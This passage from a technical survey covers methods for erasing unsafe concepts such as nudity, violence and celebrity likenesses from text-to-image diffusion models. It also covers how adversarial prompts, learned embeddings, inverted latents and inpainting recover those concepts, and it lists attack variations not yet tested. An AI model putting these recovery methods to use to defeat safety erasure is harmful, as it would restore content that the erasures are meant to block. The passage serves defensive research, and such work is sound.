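Instead, they generate an image from the prompt "naked" and add noise up to three quarters of the final timestep, T. They then denoise it with "dressed" as the prompt and "naked" as a negative prompt, so that guidance steers the image towards "dressed" and away from "naked". They accept a pair only if NudeNet detects nudity in the original image and none in the denoised one.

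This is SDEdit again, used here to remove a concept instead of restoring one. The coarse layout remains after noising, and guidance adds clothing. Facial features, textures and other details also change. If these changes vary from pair to pair, they should largely average out, but a change that occurs in every pair would become part of what the model learns to avoid.

DUO used 256 pairs for nudity, though the benefit of adding more levelled off at about 64. The more recent VisualErase (Xiang et al.) uses edited counterparts as direct denoising targets.

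### From a preference to a denoising loss

DUO treats each pair as a preference for the safe image x⁺ over the unsafe image x⁻, rather than training the model to turn x⁻ into x⁺. It applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method also used to train language models on pairs of better and worse answers.

The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every image x a reward r(x) and sets the probability of preferring x⁺ to

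P(x⁺ over x⁻) = sig(r(x⁺) − r(x⁻))

where sig(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half.

The aim is a model that earns a high reward without moving far from the original. Formally, training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the new distribution of images differs from the old one. With p_θ* for the original model's distribution, the best solution is

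p_θ(x) = p_θ*(x) exp(r(x) / β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives

r(x) = β log(p_θ(x) / p_θ*(x)) + β log Z

An image thus has a high reward if the new model makes it more likely than the original did. Only the difference between two rewards enters the Bradley–Terry model, so Z cancels. Training then minimises the negative log-probability of the stated preference:

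loss = −log sig(β [log(p_θ(x⁺) / p_θ*(x⁺)) − log(p_θ(x⁻) / p_θ*(x⁻))])

This needs no separate reward model, but a diffusion model cannot readily compute p_θ(x), because that would mean adding up every sequence of noisy latents that could end in x. An adaptation called Diffusion-DPO works with the steps of the sequence instead. At each step, the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities depends on how well each predicts the noise. Define

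Δ(x) = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² − ‖ε − ε*(x_t, t)‖²

Here x_t is the noisy version of x, and ε* is the original model's prediction. Δ(x) is positive when the trained model has become worse than the original at denoising x, which corresponds to a lower probability. The log-ratio is therefore roughly −Δ(x) times a constant, and β can absorb the constant. Because −log sig is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives an upper bound on the loss that training can estimate from one random step at a time:

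loss = −log sig(−β [Δ(x⁺) − Δ(x⁻)])

The formula in the DUO paper has a plus sign between the two errors in Δ(x⁻), but the derivation requires a minus sign. The minus sign does appear in the sentence below the formula and in the version in Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*.

### A small example

Suppose the original model has an error of 0.100 on both noisy images. Training starts from a copy of that model, so both values of Δ are zero and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.693. After some updates, the copy's error is 0.099 on the safe image and 0.104 on the unsafe one. Then Δ(x⁺) = −0.001 and Δ(x⁻) = 0.004, so the bracket equals −0.005.

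| | Start of training | Later, β = 100 | Later, β = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value inside sig | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Probability of the stated preference | 0.500 | 0.622 | 0.924 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.079 |
| Relative strength of the next update | 0.500 | 0.378 | 0.076 |

The last row is one minus the probability, which multiplies the gradient. The gradient also contains a factor of β, but Park and colleagues offset this by lowering the learning rate in proportion. With β = 500, a small difference between the images makes the updates fade, so the model stays close to the original, while with β = 100 the updates take longer to fade. As β approaches zero, the updates hardly fade, and the method simply reduces the error on safe images and raises it on unsafe ones. In that case, pictures of unrelated things changed and lost quality.

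With the misprinted plus, the model would also learn almost nothing. Δ(x⁻) would start at 0.200, so with β = 500 the value inside sig would be 100, and the loss would be almost zero before training began.

The example also shows a weakness in the correct loss. If the errors had risen to 0.110 on the safe image and 0.115 on the unsafe one, the bracket would still be −0.005 and the loss 0.079, although the model would have become worse at both. The loss depends only on the difference, so it can fall while general quality declines.

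### Preserving the output at pure noise

In preliminary experiments, Park and colleagues found that the restraint built into DPO did not protect the model's other abilities well enough. They therefore add a retention loss:

λ‖ε*(x_T) − ε_θ(x_T)‖²

As printed, the formula for the full loss subtracts this term, which would reward the model for drifting from the original. The term must be added to achieve the stated purpose.

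The term applies only at T, where the input is random noise. At lower noise levels the input would contain parts of a picture, and holding the predictions fixed there could protect the knowledge that training is meant to remove. The term made the most difference at small values of β, where pictures for ordinary COCO captions became unrecognisable without it but remained plausible with it.

This could matter for inverted latents, which enter at the same noise level and look much like random noise. If the retention loss also holds for them, the model's first prediction will be close to the original model's. The defence would then have to take effect at later steps, once the concept starts to appear.

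DUO trains low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead of the full weights. Each adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix, and in DUO this product has a rank of at most 32. DUO adds no adapters to the cross-attention layers, so that the erasure depends as little as possible on the text, whereas ESD-x trains only those layers.

It is less clear how directly DUO constrains ε_u. The formulas in the DUO paper contain no prompt, but Patel and colleagues describe preference-based unlearning as using the unwanted concept's prompt with both images. If so, the loss acts directly on the conditional prediction and affects ε_u only through the weights the two predictions share.

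### Results with prompts and learned embeddings

Park and colleagues tested DUO on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell and SneakyPrompt, and against embeddings learned on the protected model itself. The defence success rate is the share of outputs in which a detector does not find the concept. For nudity, it was nearly 90% against all these attacks. Park and colleagues recommend β = 500 if the attacker cannot see the weights, and β = 250 if the attacker can.

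Erasure barely changed general image quality. FID was 13.52 before erasure, 13.65 after erasure with β = 500, and 13.59 with β = 250. ESD, UCE and the adapter method SPM scored between 13.95 and 14.07. The CLIP score with β = 250 was 30.84, compared with 30.95 for the original model. The paper gives a CLIP score of 19.88 for β = 500, which is probably a misprint, since that setting changes the model less than β = 250 does.

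Violence was harder to erase than nudity. One adapter could not cover it, so Park and colleagues trained separate adapters for blood, suffering, guns and horror and merged them, but the defence still succeeded less often. Strengthening the erasure by lowering β from 1,000 to 500 worsened FID from 13.37 to 18.28. They attribute the difficulty to violence being a more abstract and complex concept. The image pairs may also have contributed, because changing a prompt such as "a man, suffering" to "a man, enjoying" alters much more of a picture than adding clothing does.

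Erasing a concept can also degrade images of similar concepts. After erasing violence, Park and colleagues generated images of red foods such as ketchup and strawberry jam and compared them with the original model's images using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. For one of these foods, the average distance was 0.18 at DUO's milder setting and 0.28 at its stronger one, compared with 0.58 for ESD and 0.11 for SPM.

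Against learned embeddings, DUO often produced completely corrupted images instead of dressed people, the safe alternative that the pairs were meant to teach. These images count as successful defences because the detector finds no nudity in them. Park and colleagues observe that such attacks were hard to block unless the output moved far from natural images.

*SuMa* (Nguyen, Tran and Pham, 2025) describes DUO as the only earlier method that combined robustness with good image quality, but says it works only for unsafe content. Images of naked and dressed people are clearly different, whereas editing Grumpy Cat, a particular famous cat, into an ordinary cat produces a pair of similar images, which gives preference training little difference to learn from.

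### What the tests leave open about images and latents

All of these tests used prompts or learned embeddings as input. SafeGen and DUO should have some advantage when a user supplies an image, because both train on noisy latents that show the concept. SafeGen also trains without a prompt, the condition in which most text-based erasures fail. But neither paper measures recovery from a concept image, an inverted latent or an image prompt.

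The later studies that use latents do not fill this gap. SafeGen and DUO are not among the methods that Weng and colleagues tested, the twelve in *TINA+*, or the baselines in VisualErase. The results for STEREO showed that resistance to learned embeddings is not a good substitute for testing with latents.

Neither method trains the cross-attention layers that an image-prompt adapter adds. The image features would still pass through the altered self-attention layers afterwards, which might obscure the concept, but this would need testing.

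A method can also use matched pairs without training on a latent that shows the concept. Meng and colleagues built SafePatch, a module that runs beside a frozen generator and adds a correction to its noise predictions. For each unsafe prompt, a language model changes only the offending words, and the generator produces several candidate images from the edited prompt. Automatic safety checks, a vision-language model and human reviewers then reject any candidate that is still unsafe or has lost other content.

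Training adds noise to the accepted safe image and supplies the original unsafe prompt. The module learns the correction that makes the combined prediction equal the added noise. On I2P prompts, the share of unsafe images fell from 27% to 7%; it was 11% with SafeGen.

But the noisy latent always comes from the safe image, so the module never learns to handle latents that contain nudity or violence. This may not matter against the attacker Meng and colleagues assume, who can only send prompts to an online service, but it would matter for a service that accepts images. Someone with the weights could also detach the module.

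### Preference training for few-step models

Many current image generators are distilled, meaning a second training stage has taught them to produce a picture in two to eight steps instead of 50 or more. An unwanted concept can survive this stage, and Patel and colleagues found more nudity in the output of one distilled model than in its parent's. Erasing the concept from the parent and distilling again takes much more computation than editing the distilled model directly. One distillation method takes 32 GPU-hours and another takes 36 hours on 72 GPUs, while CePU, the method Patel and colleagues propose, edits the distilled model in about 15 minutes on a single GPU.

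DUO's loss fits these models less well. In an ordinary diffusion model, the error in the predicted noise also measures the error in the predicted picture:

‖z_0 − estimate of z_0‖² = (σ_t² / α_t²)‖ε − ε_θ‖²

Raising one therefore raises the other. In latent consistency models, a common type of distilled model, the output mixes this estimate with part of the noisy input, in proportions that depend on t. This breaks the simple relation, so the noise error poorly predicts what the model will generate.

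CePU, short for Consistency-enforced Preference-driven Unlearning, uses a different error. A consistency model should predict the same finished picture from every noise level along a path. Writing f_θ(x_t) for its prediction, CePU compares two neighbouring levels, t and t − k:

C_θ(x) = ‖f_θ(x_t) − f_θ(x_{t−k})‖²

The two inputs are the same image with the same noise added at different levels. The preference loss stays the same, except that C_θ(x) − C_θ*(x) replaces Δ(x). This trains the model's two predictions to agree more closely than the original model's on the safe image and less closely on the unsafe image. A retention loss keeps predictions for safe images close to those of the original model.

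The exact likelihood also contains terms that link distant steps, but CePU's replacement drops them because they would require the whole path. Patel and colleagues call the result a heuristic, so the evidence for it is experimental.

Every preference-based method used the same image pairs, which were made with DUO's procedure. The first two rows below show how many exposed body parts NudeNet detected across six sets of adversarial or unsafe prompts. The remaining rows show how often a celebrity detector recognised the person named in the prompt.

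| Model and measure | Before erasure | DUO | CePU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamShaper V8, exposed body parts | 3,120 | 301 | 130 |
| SD-Turbo, exposed body parts | 876 | 98 | 6 |
| DreamShaper V8, Angelina Jolie (erased) | 60.9% | 0% | 0% |
| DreamShaper V8, other celebrities | 68.0% | 26.2% | 55.1% |
| DreamShaper V7, Angelina Jolie (erased) | 79.7% | 28.1% | 18.8% |
| DreamShaper V7, other celebrities | 69.1% | 42.2% | 49.6% |

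DUO removed about 90% of the detected nudity on both models, a better result than the theoretical argument might suggest. On DreamShaper V8 it also changed harmless images less than CePU did (LPIPS distance of 0.054 versus 0.083). CePU's advantage is clearer for faces. When DUO removed Jolie from DreamShaper V8, it also lost most of the other celebrities, which fits the concern that Nguyen and colleagues raised about narrow concepts. CePU kept most of them, but on V7 neither method removed Jolie completely.

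Objects raise a further problem, because they have no natural counterpart. A dressed person is the obvious alternative to a naked one, but nothing plays that role for a church or a parachute. Patel and colleagues therefore drop the safe image from the preference term and train only against the unwanted object:

loss = −log sig(β [C_θ(x⁻) − C_θ*(x⁻)])

This brings back the ambiguity that pairs were meant to resolve, so the retention loss, which uses separate images of things to keep, has to limit the damage. It appears to have done so in tests on ten object classes, where average recognition of the erased class fell from 64.1% to zero, while recognition of the other nine fell only from 62.2% to 60.9%.

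These tests also used prompts, and the models ran without classifier-free guidance, so the sampler used only the conditional prediction. The results therefore give no direct evidence of what the models would do with a concept image and an empty prompt.

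## Redirecting denoising with and without a prompt

VisualErase, which Xiang and colleagues published in October 2026, trains on pairs of images with and without the concept, as SafeGen and DUO do. Unlike them, it gives the denoiser the same explicit target twice, once with a prompt and once without. Xiang and colleagues also tested recovery from an inverted latent with an empty prompt, a test that is missing for SafeGen and DUO. This text-free probe recovered Van Gogh's style in 38 of 50 attempts on the unerased model and in none after VisualErase.

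### What the unconditional prediction contains

A denoiser without a prompt still sees the noisy latent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*, work out what a perfectly trained denoiser would do with it. Training on squared error makes the best prediction an average of all the noise that could have produced the latent, and this average splits by concept:

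ε_u(z_t) = Σ_k p(k | z_t) ε_k(z_t)

Here ε_k is the prediction for a prompt naming concept k, and p(k | z_t) is the probability that the latent came from a picture of k. When the latent is nearly all noise, no single concept has much weight. Once nudity starts to show, its weight rises towards 1, and ε_u almost equals the prediction for a prompt that asks for nudity.

Zhang and colleagues checked this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by starting with the prompt "naked woman" and removing it partway through the 50 denoising steps. Five steps with the prompt could be enough for the model to produce explicit nudity in the remaining steps. When they removed the prompt at step 31 or 41, the images looked much like those made with the prompt throughout.

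The formula also shows a weakness in targets built from text. ESD's target subtracts a multiple of ε_c − ε_u, and this difference shrinks when the latent plainly shows the concept. Suppose the prediction for the concept is 0.5 and the average prediction for everything else is 1.5. If the concept has a weight of 10%, ε_u is 1.4 and the difference is −0.9. At a weight of 90%, ε_u is 0.6 and the difference is only −0.1. The correction is therefore small when a user supplies latents made from an image of the concept.

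Zhang and colleagues' own method, Key Step Concept Unlearning (KSCU), adds an unconditional loss to an ESD-style objective. The loss moves ε_u towards

ε*_u − λ(ε*_c − ε*_u)

where the starred predictions come from the frozen model, and λ rises from 0 at the noisy end to 0.02 at the clean end. They varied the weight of this loss when erasing nudity:

| Weight of the unconditional loss | Reduction in detected nudity, ordinary prompts | Success rate of adversarial prompts | FID |
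|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2% | 57.3% | 14.1 |
| 0.0001 (default) | 96.5% | 47.2% | 14.1 |
| 0.001 | 97.3% | 30.1% | 16.3 |

Training the unconditional prediction helps even against prompts, though it lowers image quality somewhat. As with SafeGen, the benefit probably comes from weights that the conditional and unconditional predictions share. For nudity, KSCU trains every part of the U-Net except cross-attention.

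KSCU still takes its target from text and its latents from the model it is erasing the concept from. Zhang and colleagues did not test it with images or inverted latents.

### How VisualErase makes its counterparts

VisualErase takes its latents from pictures that show the concept and its targets from edited copies, which Xiang and colleagues call counterparts. The editing tools are versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that run locally.

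For Van Gogh's style, the editor redraws the whole picture as a realistic scene. To keep objects in place, it uses ControlNet, an added network that steers the generator with two maps of the original, one of soft edges and one of estimated depth. Each of 100 source images gets ten counterparts, for a total of 1,000 pairs.

For Taylor Swift, a celebrity detector locates the face and the same kind of editor replaces it with that of an invented woman, keeping the pose, expression and lighting. The pipeline then blends the new face into the original picture:

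x_ref = Ω x_edit + (1 − Ω) x_src

The mask Ω is 1 inside the edited area, 0 outside it, and between 0 and 1 along a soft border, so every pixel outside the mask is an exact copy of the original. Xiang and colleagues made six candidates for each of 50 pictures and kept the most natural-looking one of each six. The detector did not list Swift among its 20 most likely identities for any of the 300 candidates.

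For nudity, NudeNet marks the exposed areas and an inpainting model covers them with opaque clothing that suits the scene. This gives 109 pairs.

In September 2026, Xiang and colleagues tried a proprietary GPT-based image service instead, but its safety filters rejected their requests to replace Swift's face. When they gave it only descriptions of the scenes, the images looked good, but the poses, objects and viewpoints had changed. Training on these pairs would have mixed those changes with the change in identity.

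### The denoising target

Training starts by adding noise to the latent of the source picture:

z_t = α_t z_src + σ_t ε

As with SafeGen, the target is the prediction whose implied finished picture, (z_t − σ_t ε_θ) / α_t, equals the latent of the edited copy, z_ref:

target = (z_t − α_t z_ref) / σ_t

Substituting the first formula for z_t splits this into the ordinary target and a correction:

target = ε + (α_t / σ_t)(z_src − z_ref)

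VisualErase keeps the factor α_t / σ_t that SafeGen's published loss omits. Its target, unlike ESD's, does not depend on the frozen model's predictions, so it does not weaken when ε_c and ε_u agree.

For example, suppose one entry of the latent has z_src = 1, z_ref = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, with α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6. The noisy value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, and the target is (1.1 − 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.6, or about 1.57. Predicting 1.57 implies a clean value of (1.1 − 0.6 × 1.57) / 0.8, or about 0.2, which is the counterpart's value. The ordinary prediction of 0.5 would imply 1, the source's value.

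The correction grows as the noise falls. For the same pair of values:

| α | σ | α / σ | Correction | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.141 | 7.02 | 5.61 | 6.11 |

At the noisy end, a small change in the predicted noise moves the implied picture a long way. Near the clean end, the latent already largely determines the picture, so only a large change in the prediction can redirect it. Because the loss squares the error, a model that still predicts the source has a loss of about 0.006 in the first row and about 31.5 in the last. The published losses are not weighted by noise level to offset this difference, so the objective penalizes the model most on nearly finished pictures, where the concept is easiest to see.

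Some of Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that late steps deserve this emphasis. Leaving the final steps out of KSCU's training raised the success rate of adversarial prompts from 47.2% to 89.3%. Restricting ESD to the first 70% of steps also damaged the model badly, with an FID of 69.7, compared with 15.2 for the last 70%. But both methods use text-based targets, so these results support VisualErase only indirectly.

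Reaching the counterpart takes more than one sampling step. If a deterministic sampler moves from α = 0.8 to α = 0.9 in the example, the new value is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.436 × 1.57, or about 0.86. With the original noise, the source would give 1.12 and the counterpart 0.40, so the new latent corresponds to a blend of roughly 65% source and 35% counterpart. VisualErase trains on noisy sources and noisy counterparts but not on blends of them, so it relies on the denoiser to generalise to such blends.

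### The three losses

Each update runs the denoiser on the same noisy source latent with the source's prompt c and with an empty prompt, ∅. Two losses compare the predictions with the target:

conditional loss = ‖ε_θ(z_t, c, t) − target‖²

unconditional loss = ‖ε_θ(z_t, ∅, t) − target‖²

Using the same target for the predictions with and without the prompt keeps classifier-free guidance from changing the result. If both predictions match the target, their difference is zero, so the guided prediction equals the target at any guidance strength.

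In the same example, suppose training moved the conditional prediction to 1.57 but left the unconditional one at 0.5. With s = 7.5, the guided prediction would be 8.5 and the implied clean value −5, far beyond the counterpart's 0.2. If only the unconditional prediction moved, the guided prediction would be about −6.4 and the implied clean value 6.2, far beyond the source in the other direction. In a real network, shared weights would keep the two predictions from separating so completely.

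The third loss protects other content. It adds noise to the counterpart and asks the trained model to match the frozen one:

retention loss = ‖ε_θ(z_tʳᵉᶠ, c_r, t) − ε*(z_tʳᵉᶠ, c_r, t)‖²

Here z_tʳᵉᶠ is the noisy counterpart, and c_r is either the source's prompt or an empty one, chosen at random. DUO's retention loss applies only at pure noise, but this one covers other noise levels too. For style and identity, training runs for 1,000 updates on batches of four pairs, with weights of 0.5 for the conditional and unconditional losses and 1 for retention.

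Redirection and retention should conflict less than one might expect, because the correction is small near the noisy end, where the model can hardly distinguish a noisy source from a noisy counterpart. The correction is large near the clean end, but the two pictures are easy to tell apart there.

The source's prompt could also cause a conflict. If it names Van Gogh, the frozen model's prediction for the realistic counterpart will lean towards his style, and the retention loss will train the new model to copy that prediction. Any such effect seems to have been weak, because the style classifier detected Van Gogh in 0% of images from ordinary prompts, down from 76% before erasure.

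### What each loss contributes

Xiang and colleagues trained versions without some of the losses and tested each on Van Gogh's style. The first row shows the unerased model.

| Losses used | Text-free recovery | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 14.0 | 26.6 |
| Conditional | 66% | 16.0 | 26.8 |
| Unconditional | 2% | 25.3 | 26.5 |
| Conditional and unconditional | 0% | 22.0 | 26.5 |
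| Both, with retention | 0% | 14.7 | 26.5 |

With the conditional loss alone, the model trained on noisy pictures in Van Gogh's style, had an explicit target for each and could change every attention layer. Recovery still fell by only ten percentage points, or five pictures out of 50. Training on pictures of the concept is therefore not enough to prevent recovery if every example comes with a prompt. This suggests that DUO may also be vulnerable, if its loss uses the concept's prompt as Patel and colleagues describe.

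The unconditional loss prevents nearly all recovery but does the most damage to general image quality. Guidance uses ε_u for every prompt, so changing it also affects images of unrelated things. The retention loss repairs most of this damage. CLIP scores hardly change from row to row, which suggests that the damaged models' images still matched the prompts but looked less like real photographs.

The benefit of the conditional loss is harder to judge. This loss is mainly meant to stop prompts from producing the concept, but the ablation includes no results for prompts. Adding it to the unconditional loss prevented one more recovery in 50 and lowered FID from 25.3 to 22.0.

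### Which layers have to change

A second set of experiments used all three losses but trained different parts of the U-Net. The adversarial prompts come from UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Layers trained | Weights (millions) | Adversarial prompts | Text-free recovery | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention, keys and values only | 19.2 | 2% | 46% | 21.1 |
| All of cross-attention | 44.0 | 0% | 2% | 17.4 |
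| All of self-attention | 49.6 | 6% | 0% | 14.2 |
| Both kinds of attention | 93.5 | 0% | 0% | 14.7 |
| Everything except cross-attention | 815.4 | 2% | 0% | 14.5 |
| All linear and convolutional layers | 859.3 | 0% | 0% | 14.4 |

Closed-form methods such as UCE edit the key and value matrices in cross-attention. With an empty prompt, these matrices receive the same text vectors for every picture. Editing them changes what the layer can add to a picture, but not how the layer processes the image features, which depends on the query matrix. The output matrix then maps the result back to the image features. Also training the query and output matrices cut recovery from 46% to 2%, without any change to self-attention.

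Training self-attention alone stopped the text-free probe and gave the lowest FID, but three of 50 adversarial prompts succeeded. Xiang and colleagues chose to train both kinds of attention for style and identity. The evidence for this choice is thin, since the difference between three successes and none could easily be chance. Training all linear and convolutional layers worked equally well and gave a slightly better FID, but changed about nine times as many weights.

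For nudity, training both kinds of attention layers still left text-free recovery at 6.8%, or eight of 118 cases. Training everything except cross-attention reduced this to one case but raised FID from 15.5 to 16.7. Xiang and colleagues then measured how large the gradients of the conditional and unconditional losses were for each of these weights in the original model. They trained only the 10% with the largest gradients, resetting all the others after every update. This version reached 0% recovery with an FID of 15.5, after 5,000 updates instead of 1,000.

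Selections based on two separate halves of the training pairs had an overlap of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. But training the top 50% also gave 0% recovery, and training the top 25% gave one recovery, so the recovery results do not show which share is best. Xiang and colleagues also compared all six versions on the test used for the headline result, which makes that result slightly optimistic.

Other groups have compared ESD-x, which trains only cross-attention, with ESD-u, which trains the rest, and their results also show that the choice of layers matters. When Shi and colleagues added a concept's direction to the internal activations, cats returned in 74% of images after ESD-x but in 10% after ESD-u. For nudity, the rates were 71% and 48%, but bicycles returned in every image after both. Lu and colleagues found a similar difference using learned embeddings, which recovered the concept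 in 65.9% of images after ESD-x and 31.8% after ESD-u. When the original model ran the first ten of 50 denoising steps, the ESD-x model completed the concept in 54.8% of cases and the ESD-u model in 36.9%.

Inpainting nearly closed the gap. In Lu and colleagues' test, a classifier recognised the concept in 69.1% of inpainted pictures after ESD-x and 68.5% after ESD-u, compared with 77.7% for the unerased model. The classifier's input was the whole picture, including the unmasked part, so these rates overstate how often the models generated the concept. Within the filled area, similarity to the concept's name was clearly lower after ESD-u (23.9, compared with 26.8 after ESD-x and 29.5 before erasure).

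### Comparison with other defences

The table compares VisualErase with AdvUnlearn, STEREO and SalUn, three methods that resist text attacks relatively well. SalUn trains only the weights that matter most for the concept. The nudity figures appear twice because Xiang and colleagues replaced NudeNet, the usual test for nudity, with a stricter one. A dash marks combinations they did not test.

| Measure | Unerased | AdvUnlearn | STEREO | SalUn | VisualErase |
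|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-free recovery, Van Gogh | 76% | 68% | 46% | – | 0% |
| Text-free recovery, nudity, new judge | 42.4% | 44.9% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Text-free recovery, nudity, NudeNet | 100% | 92.4% | 97.5% | 73.7% | 19.5% |
| Text-free recovery, Taylor Swift | 100% | – | 94% | – | 6% |
| FID after erasing Van Gogh | 14.0 | 14.1 | 15.8 | – | 14.7 |
| FID after erasing nudity | 14.0 | 15.4 | 15.7 | 31.1 | 15.5 |
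| FID after erasing Taylor Swift | 14.0 | – | 18.3 | – | 13.8 |

The unerased column gives a baseline that the main results of *TINA+* lack. Van Gogh's style was recovered 76% of the time from the original model, so most of the methods tested there had barely reduced recovery, though STEREO clearly did, to 46%. For nudity under the new judge, the eight competing methods scored between 39.0% and 47.5%, about the same as the unerased model.

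VisualErase also resisted the study's other six attacks, which work through text by searching for prompts or learning embeddings. None recovered Van Gogh's style, and under the new judge only one attempt recovered nudity. For Taylor Swift, three of the attacks had success rates of 4%, 4% and 8% against VisualErase, whereas none of the six succeeded against STEREO.

General quality changed little. CLIP scores stayed within 0.1 of the original 26.6 for all three concepts, and FID rose by 1.5 at most. The slightly lower FID after erasing Swift does not mean the model improved, because FID can fall even when CLIP scores get worse. MACE, another erasure method, lowered FID to 12.4 when it removed Van Gogh, but its CLIP score fell to 23.5.

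On one H100 GPU, erasing Van Gogh took 14.2 minutes with VisualErase and 30.0 minutes with STEREO, excluding data preparation. Preparing STEREO's images took another 11.8 minutes, but Xiang and colleagues don't report how long it took to make VisualErase's 1,000 counterparts, so its total could be longer.

### How the nudity judge affects the results

Besides censored images, NudeNet wrongly flagged male torsos, armour and puppets. Xiang and colleagues' new judge combines NudeNet with two questions to LlavaGuard, a vision-language model built for safety checks. The judge counts an image as nudity only if explicit anatomy is recognisable. On 83 labelled images, it found 15 of the 19 that showed nudity and wrongly flagged none of the other 64. Xiang and colleagues used the same images to set its thresholds, so it may be less accurate on new ones.

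The new judge misses about a fifth of real cases, which makes every method look better but does not explain VisualErase's lead. With NudeNet as the judge, text-free recovery is 19.5% for VisualErase and 73.7% for the next-best method. That lead disappears for adversarial prompts, where NudeNet flags 30.5% of cases for VisualErase, 25.4% for STEREO and 13.4% for SalUn. The new judge found no recognisable nudity in any of VisualErase's flagged cases.

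The test set is also less demanding than its 118 cases suggest. The new judge detects nudity in only 42.4% of the unerased model's text-free results, so only about 50 cases could have shown a recovery by that standard.

Some of VisualErase's outputs show clothed people, as the counterparts do. Others contain a local blur or a texture like a censor's mosaic, which the new judge classifies as successful erasure. SafeGen drew criticism for similar mosaics, but VisualErase's only target was natural clothing. The squared-error loss may be responsible. When a noisy latent does not determine which clothes the person in the counterpart wears, the prediction with the lowest error is an average of several possibilities, which looks blurred.

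Classifier errors affect the other concepts too. The classifier counted eight outputs from the three text attacks on Taylor Swift as recoveries, but Xiang and colleagues judged that none looked like her. They do not attribute the three text-free recoveries to classifier error, and these may be genuine. The classifier mistook blurred objects, fishing scenes and other fish for tench so often that they published example pictures without recovery rates. The missing rates leave a considerable gap, because objects were the largest category in the tests of *TINA+*.

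### Generalisation to other pictures and styles

Xiang and colleagues do not say whether the training and test pictures are separate. They use 50 training pairs and 50 test pictures for Taylor Swift, and 109 training pairs and 118 test cases for nudity. If the sets overlap, the text-free results partly measure whether the model learned to redirect particular pictures. Text attacks can generate new pictures, so their low success suggests broader erasure, but it cannot replace a text-free test on unseen pictures.

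The results also cover only one artist and one celebrity, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Even with separate pictures, zero recoveries in 50 attempts would be compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 6%. The target should carry over to newer models, though Xiang and colleagues did not try this. For a flow-matching model, which predicts a velocity from the clean picture towards the noise, the target would be (z_t − z_ref) / σ_t by the same reasoning.

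The study does not show whether the model can still produce other painters' styles after Van Gogh's is erased. Each pair contrasts a picture in Van Gogh's style with a realistic scene, so the difference the pairs share includes much of what separates any painting from a photograph. The retention loss uses only the realistic counterparts, so it does nothing directly to protect the styles of Monet or Munch. FID and CLIP score would probably not reflect damage to those styles. The study also does not report whether the model can still depict other celebrities after Taylor Swift is erased.

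### Attacks that remain untested

Qianlong Xiang is the lead author of both *TINA+* and VisualErase, and no other group appears to have tested the defence yet. The training uses no attack outputs, but its conditions are almost the same as the probe's, since both use noisy latents of the concept and an empty prompt. The defence is therefore more likely to succeed against this probe than against a different one.

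An easy variation would be to combine an inverted latent with a neutral prompt. VisualErase trains with the source's own prompt and an empty one, whereas Weng and colleagues also tested "image" and "object". Another variation would be to compute the latents on the original model, since *TINA+* computes them on the erased model. The study also lacks a control that inverts unrelated photographs and paintings before and after erasure.

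None of the seven attacks uses an image prompt. The added attention layers of an image-prompt adapter would feed the denoiser features that were absent from this training. The attacks also leave out inpainting, which Lu and colleagues have shown can expose weaknesses in models that resist recovery through text. After STEREO, learned embeddings recovered the concept in 6.3% of images, but the classifier still recognised it in 63.8% of inpainted images. Inpainting would be a demanding test for VisualErase because the sampler keeps restoring the visible part of the original while the denoiser pushes the whole image towards a version without the concept.

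## Erasing with text and reference images together

SafeGen, DUO and VisualErase give the denoiser pictures of the concept to denoise. A picture can also serve as a condition alongside the prompt, so that training changes the model's response to visual features as well as to words. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Co-Erasing, which uses pictures this way. A later method, TICoE, also combines text and images but feeds the image in at a different point.

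### The limits of word lists

A simpler way to cover more of a concept is to erase more words. Li, Xu and colleagues used ESD to erase nudity with lists of one to ten words, such as "unclothed" and "obscene". The middle columns show how often prompts still produced nudity.

| Words in the list | Unmodified prompts | Adversarial prompts | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4% | 76.1% | 17.3 | 30.2 |
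| 4 | 11.0% | 58.5% | 17.2 | 30.4 |
| 7 | 4.2% | 38.1% | 17.5 | 29.8 |
| 10 | 3.4% | 29.7% | 17.8 | 29.6 |

They conclude that longer lists soon stop helping and lower image quality. The figures only partly support this. The rate for unmodified prompts levels off after seven words, but the rate for adversarial prompts is still falling at ten, the longest list tested. FID rises by only half a point, and Co-Erasing's own FID is higher, at 18.8.

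Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), who developed TICoE, provide better evidence in *Beyond Text Prompts*. They gave several methods the same bank of phrases about guns. For ESD, adversarial prompts still succeeded 20% of the time, while the share of recognisable cameras, a related object, fell from 68% to 60%. For UCE, the success rate of adversarial prompts fell from 36% to 20%, but the share of recognisable cameras fell from 87% to 40%.

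Some gaps are hard to fill with any list. Li, Xu and colleagues found prompts in which "rhodesian" or "birth" triggered nudity. In *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that some methods suppress bloodshed but still allow gunfights and riots. Their own method instead represents violence with clusters of image embeddings.

Li, Xu and colleagues also compared CLIP embeddings and found that nude images produced by erased models were closer to other nude images than to the word "nudity". This is weak evidence that images describe the concept better, because CLIP tends to place any two images closer together than an image and a text.

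### How Co-Erasing trains

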